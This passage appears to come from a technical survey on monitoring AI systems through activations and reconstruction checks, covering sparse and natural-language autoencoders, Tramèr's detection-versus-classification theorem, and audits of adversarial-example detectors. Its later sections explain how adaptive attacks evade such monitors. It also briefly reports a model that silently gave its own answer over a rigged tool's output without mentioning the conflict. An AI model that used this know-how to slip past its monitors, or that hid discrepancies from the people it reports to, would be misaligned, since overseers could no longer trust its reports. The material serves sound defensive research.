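A monitor can also read an AI system's activations, which may contain information that its text leaves out. Anthropic is putting more effort into this because its researchers worry that models increasingly do their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning.

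*Sparse autoencoders* encode and decode these activations. For an activation vector h, the encoder computes z = ReLU(Wh + b) and the decoder returns Dz, where the matrices W and D and the vector b are learned in training. The code z has many more numbers than h, but training penalises large codes so that most of the numbers are zero. Researchers can often interpret the nonzero numbers as concepts, such as a language or a topic.

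An autoencoder with such a wide code may copy an unusual activation well by using more concepts. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, therefore combine the reconstruction error with a penalty for rare concepts in what they call an *energy score*:

F(h) = ‖h − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of that data in which concept i is active. The logarithm is 4.6 for a concept that is active 1% of the time and 0 for one that is active half the time. The second term works much like the penalty for unusual codes in a variational autoencoder.

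Suresh and colleagues tested the score on a small language model trained only on simple stories without typos. The average score was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 when half the words had a typo, an increase of about 8%. With typos in 20% of words, the scores overlapped substantially with those of the training data. Such a check would have trouble detecting slight manipulation and would also tend to flag honest users who make many typos.

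They also studied 9,938 jailbreak prompts on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 100 concepts most strongly associated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3. This is limited evidence for detection. The researchers chose the concepts for their association with success, so a difference was likely, and the count doesn't include reconstruction error. Both groups were jailbreak attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how often normal prompts would cause a false alarm. The prompts came from an existing collection, and nobody had designed them to keep the energy score low.

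### Translating activations into text

Other tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. Researchers train some of these tools, called *activation oracles*, to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers are already known, for example from the system prompt. Activation oracles don't have to reconstruct the activation, so they produce no reconstruction error to use as a check.

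*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), by contrast, do learn by a round trip. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h and writes a short text z. The *reconstructor* reads only that text and produces a vector AR(z). Both learn to reduce the error

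‖h − AR(z)‖²

The verbalizer and the reconstructor first train on summaries that Claude wrote, because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense. The reconstructor then learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns a higher reward when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation more accurately from its text.

The NLAs explained between 60% and 80% of the variance in the activations, so even normal activations had considerable reconstruction errors. A change caused by a manipulated input could easily be too small to distinguish from these errors. A manipulated input also may not cause an unusual error. If an agent obeys a fluent injected instruction, its activations may look like those of any agent that is following instructions, and the NLA could describe and reconstruct them well. Any sign of the manipulation would then be in the description rather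 than the error.

In one case study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and registered that something was incorrect when it gave that answer. A monitor that read these descriptions might have detected the discrepancy, regardless of the reconstruction error.

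No study appears to have tested an NLA's reconstruction error as a sign of tampering. Researchers have mainly used this error to train NLAs and judge their descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the error is of limited use even for these purposes, because a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation. The text can still be wrong about what the activation does.

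Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false statements in the descriptions. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that was not in the passage. When they deleted individual claims from the descriptions, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to make the reconstructor more than a weak check on any single claim. Broad themes, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words, were more reliable.

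Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identifies a further limitation. Descriptions that fit different sets of possible activations can receive the same reconstruction reward. Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation is a single number. One description fits only −1 and 1, which are equally likely, and another fits a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The reconstructor's best guess is 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1. If the verbalizer gave the first description for an activation of 0, the error would be zero, even though that description rules out 0. Ordinary autoencoders have the same fault when they perfectly copy a point midway between two clusters.

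Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness from ordinary NLA training while limiting the growth of unsupported details. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but they studied Claude models and measured it differently.)

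Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs can reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model silently made something up, which is closer to what a monitor needs to do. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made it worse. Since longer training generally improves reconstruction, a more accurate round trip does not guarantee a better monitor.

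Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, then testing these with other methods that may cost more.

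## Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Most of the reconstruction checks that faced well-designed adaptive attacks lost much of their accuracy. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to expect this by proving that detection is not much easier than robust classification. Anyone who can detect manipulations up to a certain size can also, given unlimited computing time, classify inputs correctly despite manipulations of half that size. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it seemed easier, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an input, while a robust classifier has to label the input correctly anyway.

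### The picture from error-correcting codes

Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", and noise may flip some digits. A receiver who gets 011 knows there was an error, because 011 isn't a valid message. The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits this way, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. If at most one digit can have flipped, the receiver can also correct the error, because 011 must have started as 111, but if two can have flipped, 011 could have started as either message.

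This code detects two errors and corrects one. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many, because detecting them requires the valid messages to lie far enough apart. Tramèr treats normal images as the valid messages and an attacker's changes as the errors, and measures distance in pixel values instead of flipped digits.

### The theorem and its proof

A monitor with a reconstruction check is a detector in Tramèr's sense because it either labels an input or rejects it. A detector succeeds on a normal input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every other input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. A detector that rejects everything fails because it must label x itself. A classifier cannot reject inputs, and it succeeds on x at distance ε/2 if it correctly labels every input within ε/2 of x.

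The theorem states that any detector can be turned into a classifier that succeeds at ε/2 on every input where the detector succeeds at ε. When the classifier receives an input x̂, it works as follows:

- It runs the detector on x̂ and returns the label if there is one.
- If the detector rejects x̂, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label.
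- If no such input exists, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the detector succeeds on x, and an attacker has changed x into x̂ by moving it at most ε/2. If the detector labels x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other accepted input x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

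d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector gives no wrong label within ε of x, so its label for x′ is also correct.

The search makes the classifier useless in practice. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, so there are up to about 10^2,931 candidates. Gradient descent could be faster but might miss the accepted inputs.

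Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. This detector labels x̂ with the classifier, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input with a different label, and rejects x̂ if it finds one. Suppose the classifier succeeds on x. All inputs within ε/2 of x then have the correct label, so the detector accepts x. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the midpoint between x and x̂ lies within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is close to x. If x̂ has a wrong label, the search around x̂ can therefore find the midpoint, whose label differs, and the detector rejects x̂. (This step needs midpoints to exist, as they do for the usual distances between images.)

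### A claim of 90%, then and now

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The second is that a defence that can reject inputs has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defence. An expert would have doubted the first claim immediately, because the best classifier trained without external data reached about 79% at 4/255. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first if computing time is ignored, even though it sounds more modest.

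The records have risen since. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modified classifiers already trained on attacked images so that they ignore small variations in their internal features. The modified classifiers reached a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% at 4/255 on ImageNet. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 186 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and still lists the CIFAR-10 result as the best.

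RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, so the current best accuracy at 4/255 has to be estimated. On a smaller network, Amini and colleagues measured 84.6% accuracy on unaltered images, 68.9% at 4/255 and 49.1% at 8/255, so a little under half of the total loss had occurred by 4/255. The record model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. If it loses accuracy in the same proportion, it would reach about 85% at 4/255.

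| Claim with rejection allowed | What it implies without rejection | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 90% at 8/255 | 90% at 4/255 | about 79% in 2021, perhaps 85% now |
| CIFAR-10, 90% at 16/255 | 90% at 8/255 | 75.3% now |
| ImageNet, 90% at 8/255 | 90% at 4/255 | 62.1% now |

Tramèr's original example is therefore less surprising now, but the same claim about ImageNet would still be extraordinary, because the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison labels only 91.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly even without an attack.

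The CIFAR-10 claim at 16/255 would be just as surprising. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained many classifiers of different sizes and estimated that robust accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90%, however much computation developers use. They estimated that three people from their team would average about the same accuracy, assuming that people would correctly label every attacked image that their best model got right. Matching that level with current methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

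Applying the converse to the current ImageNet record holder would give a detector that works at 8/255. But the detector would reject at least 17% of the normal images that the classifier labels correctly, because an attack of 4/255 can change their labels. That is far too many false positives for a monitor that blocks inputs.

### Whether computing time could explain the gap

The theorem shows that a strong detector can be turned into a robust classifier, but only a slow one, so it casts doubt on detection claims only if extra computation does little to make classifiers more robust. Tramèr argues that the main limit is data rather than computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones. Earlier researchers had proved, for a simple artificial problem, that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification,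 however much computation is available.

Bartoldson and colleagues' results weaken this argument somewhat. They trained one model entirely on images from generative models, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, slightly above the previous record. Computation can thus replace some of the missing data. But they used that computation for training, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses it on each new input. Diffusion purification also uses extra computation on each input, and it was less robust than adversarial training.

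Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a classifier has guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector has 37% at 8/255. At twice these distances, the figures are 33% and 32%. Tramèr cautions that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computation would certainly help to establish such guarantees.

### Fourteen published detectors

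Tramèr used the theorem to audit 14 published detectors. Many papers did not report robust accuracy with detection, so he calculated a lower limit for it:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − F − M − R

One CIFAR-10 detector, which allowed changes with an overall length of up to 4, had a false positive rate (F) of 20%, a miss rate (M) of 19% and a classification error on normal inputs (R) of 5%. These rates imply a classifier that is at least 1 − F − M − R = 56% accurate on inputs manipulated by changes of length up to 2. The best classifier at that length reached only 10%.

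The clearest use of reconstruction among the 14 was a generative classifier by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), which passed each image through several encoder-decoder models and scored how well the image fit each class. Feinman and colleagues (2017) used a density model of a network's internal features. Hendrycks and Gimpel's main detector used PCA but no reconstruction. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) compared a classifier's scores before and after adding noise to the image.

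| Detector | Dataset and size of change | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | CIFAR-10, 26/255 per value | at least 80% | 44% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, length 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 10/255 per value | at least 76% | 30% |
| Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann | CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |

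In 12 of the 14 cases, the detection result implied a classifier better than the best one known. Tramèr describes these classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most but not all. The classifier implied by Feinman and colleagues' result beats the best known one by seven points, and another beats it by only two.

Better classifiers have since made some of the claims less remarkable. One detector implied 68% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255, when the best classifier had 55%. Today's best classifier probably exceeds 68% at 1/255, since it still reaches 62% at 4/255. But the results of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma and of Hendrycks and Gimpel imply 80% at 13/255 on CIFAR-10 and 76% at 5/255 on ImageNet, which are still higher than anything on RobustBench.

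Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, so their numbers don't estimate the worst case. Tramèr's calculation shows how implausible the numbers would be as worst-case estimates.

A detector can pass this comparison and still fail against an adaptive attack. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's 66% was below the 79% limit, but such an attack had already reduced their detector's accuracy to 0%. The comparison can also show that a result is unremarkable. On CIFAR-10, 28.9% of attacks succeeded undetected against Qin and colleagues' deflection system, so its robust accuracy with detection was at most about 71% at 8/255, too low to imply a record in classification.

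### Two earlier audits

By 2022, researchers had good reason to distrust detection results. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined from seven papers. Six were much less effective than reported, even against an attacker who didn't know the detector existed. Against a white-box attacker, who had full knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

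One of their experiments tested a setup almost identical to the flat-subspace autoencoder. They used PCA to project each MNIST digit onto a few main directions, reconstructed the image from that projection, and trained a classifier on the reconstructions. The classifier was no more robust than an unprotected network. They could also evade Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector by changing images only along the main directions, where a linear autoencoder reproduces every change perfectly.

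On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues' density model rated the manipulated image as more likely than the original 80% of the time, a failure similar to the likelihood reversals for house numbers. The most resistant of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the predictions varied. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took changes about five times as large as usual, though people still couldn't see them.

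Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and greatly weakened or defeated all of them, although the developers had already tested most of these with adaptive attacks. The developers of 12 defences replied and confirmed the results.

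Two of the 13 defenses reconstruct their inputs. One is Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's generative classifier, which combines four measurements for each class and rejects images with unusual class scores. Its developers had attacked all its parts at once without success. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four measurements had much influence, so they attacked that one. To avoid rejection, they made the altered image's class scores match those of a normal image from another class. The attack reduced accuracy to 1% with perturbations of up to 8/255.

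The other, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and fills them in again before classifying the image. Its developers had tested it with approximate gradients but had not averaged over the random deletions. Averaging over them reduced accuracy to 15%. The attack did no better when the researchers removed the reconstruction step, so the remaining robustness apparently came from the classifier's training.

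### What a sound test of a reconstruction check requires

A sound test attacks the monitor, encoder, decoder and threshold together, with full knowledge of their parameters, as in the attack that broke MagNet. If the check uses randomness, the attack has to average over it. To be strong, the attack also needs an objective that improves only when the attacker gets closer to success.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the randomised detector show how much the objective matters. Their first attack combined the classifier and the detector in one formula that gradient descent handled badly, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Their next attack sampled several versions of the network, required the wrong label from each, and succeeded 98% of the time. Someone testing a reconstruction check could similarly bring the manipulated input's code and monitor scores close to those of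 a chosen normal, harmless input, instead of only penalising a high reconstruction error.

The tester also has to run the attack until it stops improving. For one defence in the 2020 audit, tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps instead of 10 lowered it to 10%, three repetitions lowered it to 7%, and a different attack on the images still classified correctly lowered it to 0%. An input counts as protected only if every attack on it fails, so averaging the results of several attacks overstates the protection.

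A simple way to check an attack is to remove the limit on how much it may change the input. The attack should then always succeed, because the attacker could replace the harmful input with a normal harmless one. One team tested a detector for manipulated speech with an attack that often failed even without a limit. Tramèr and colleagues recognised that the attack was faulty and corrected it. Their version succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed against an unprotected system. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy across a range of limits, which makes such faults easier to see.

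Carlini and Wagner ask for detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%, but a monitor that blocks inputs needs them at 0.1% or below. Readers can't calculate robust accuracy with detection from an AUROC alone, so they can't compare the detector with the best classifiers at half the perturbation budget. The test should also include the same monitor without the check, since Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences made adversarially trained classifiers weaker.

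Independent testers need the code and enough inputs to rule out a high attack success rate, and ten attacks are too few for that. Automated attacks are a useful start but don't replace people who study the particular defence. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the 13 defences in the 2020 audit. On two of them it only partly succeeded, while hand-designed attacks broke both completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many detectors.

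### Where the theorem stops

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. Any improvement in robust classification should make better detectors possible, and the option to reject inputs provides some benefit. By the theorem's converse, a slow detector built from Amini and colleagues' smaller network could succeed on about 69% of images at 8/255, where the classifier alone succeeds on 49%, but it would again reject many normal images.

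The theorem also treats a monitor's task as more symmetrical than it usually is. If an operator blocks every input that the monitor or the check flags, the two together form a classifier with the outputs "block" and "pass". This classifier must block harmful inputs even after changes of the full size ε, but it only has to pass harmless inputs that nobody has altered. RobustBench requires robustness for every class, so its records are only a rough guide to this one-sided task. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who want false alarms, because it counts every rejection of an altered input as a success.

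Tramèr's definition of success is worst-case, so the detector fails on x if even one permitted change defeats it, however hard that change is to find. An attacker who can submit only a few inputs and gets no gradients may never find it, so a check could stop most such attackers while doing badly by Tramèr's measure. That protection would need to be measured separately, by giving attackers a realistic number of attempts.

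Attackers often control only part of an input, such as one web page among the documents an agent reads. The proof still works if they can't change anything else, since the search can be restricted in the same way. But the comparison then requires the best classifier against that restricted attacker, which the image records don't include. The proof fails for patches stuck onto a picture, because the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

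For text, one could count replaced words, which satisfies the condition. A detector that withstands two replaced words then implies a classifier that withstands one, but a detector that withstands only one implies no robustness in a classifier, because half of one rounds down to zero. An attacker who writes a whole web page or prompt isn't limited to a set number of replaced words, and may not have started from a normal text.

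Large budgets cause a related problem for images. One of the 14 detectors was claimed to work on MNIST against changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often turn a 4 into a real 9, which the detector has to accept as normal. Bartoldson and colleagues found milder cases on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, where they classed 727 of the 10,000 attacked test images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original object. A failure on one of these images is weak evidence against the defence.
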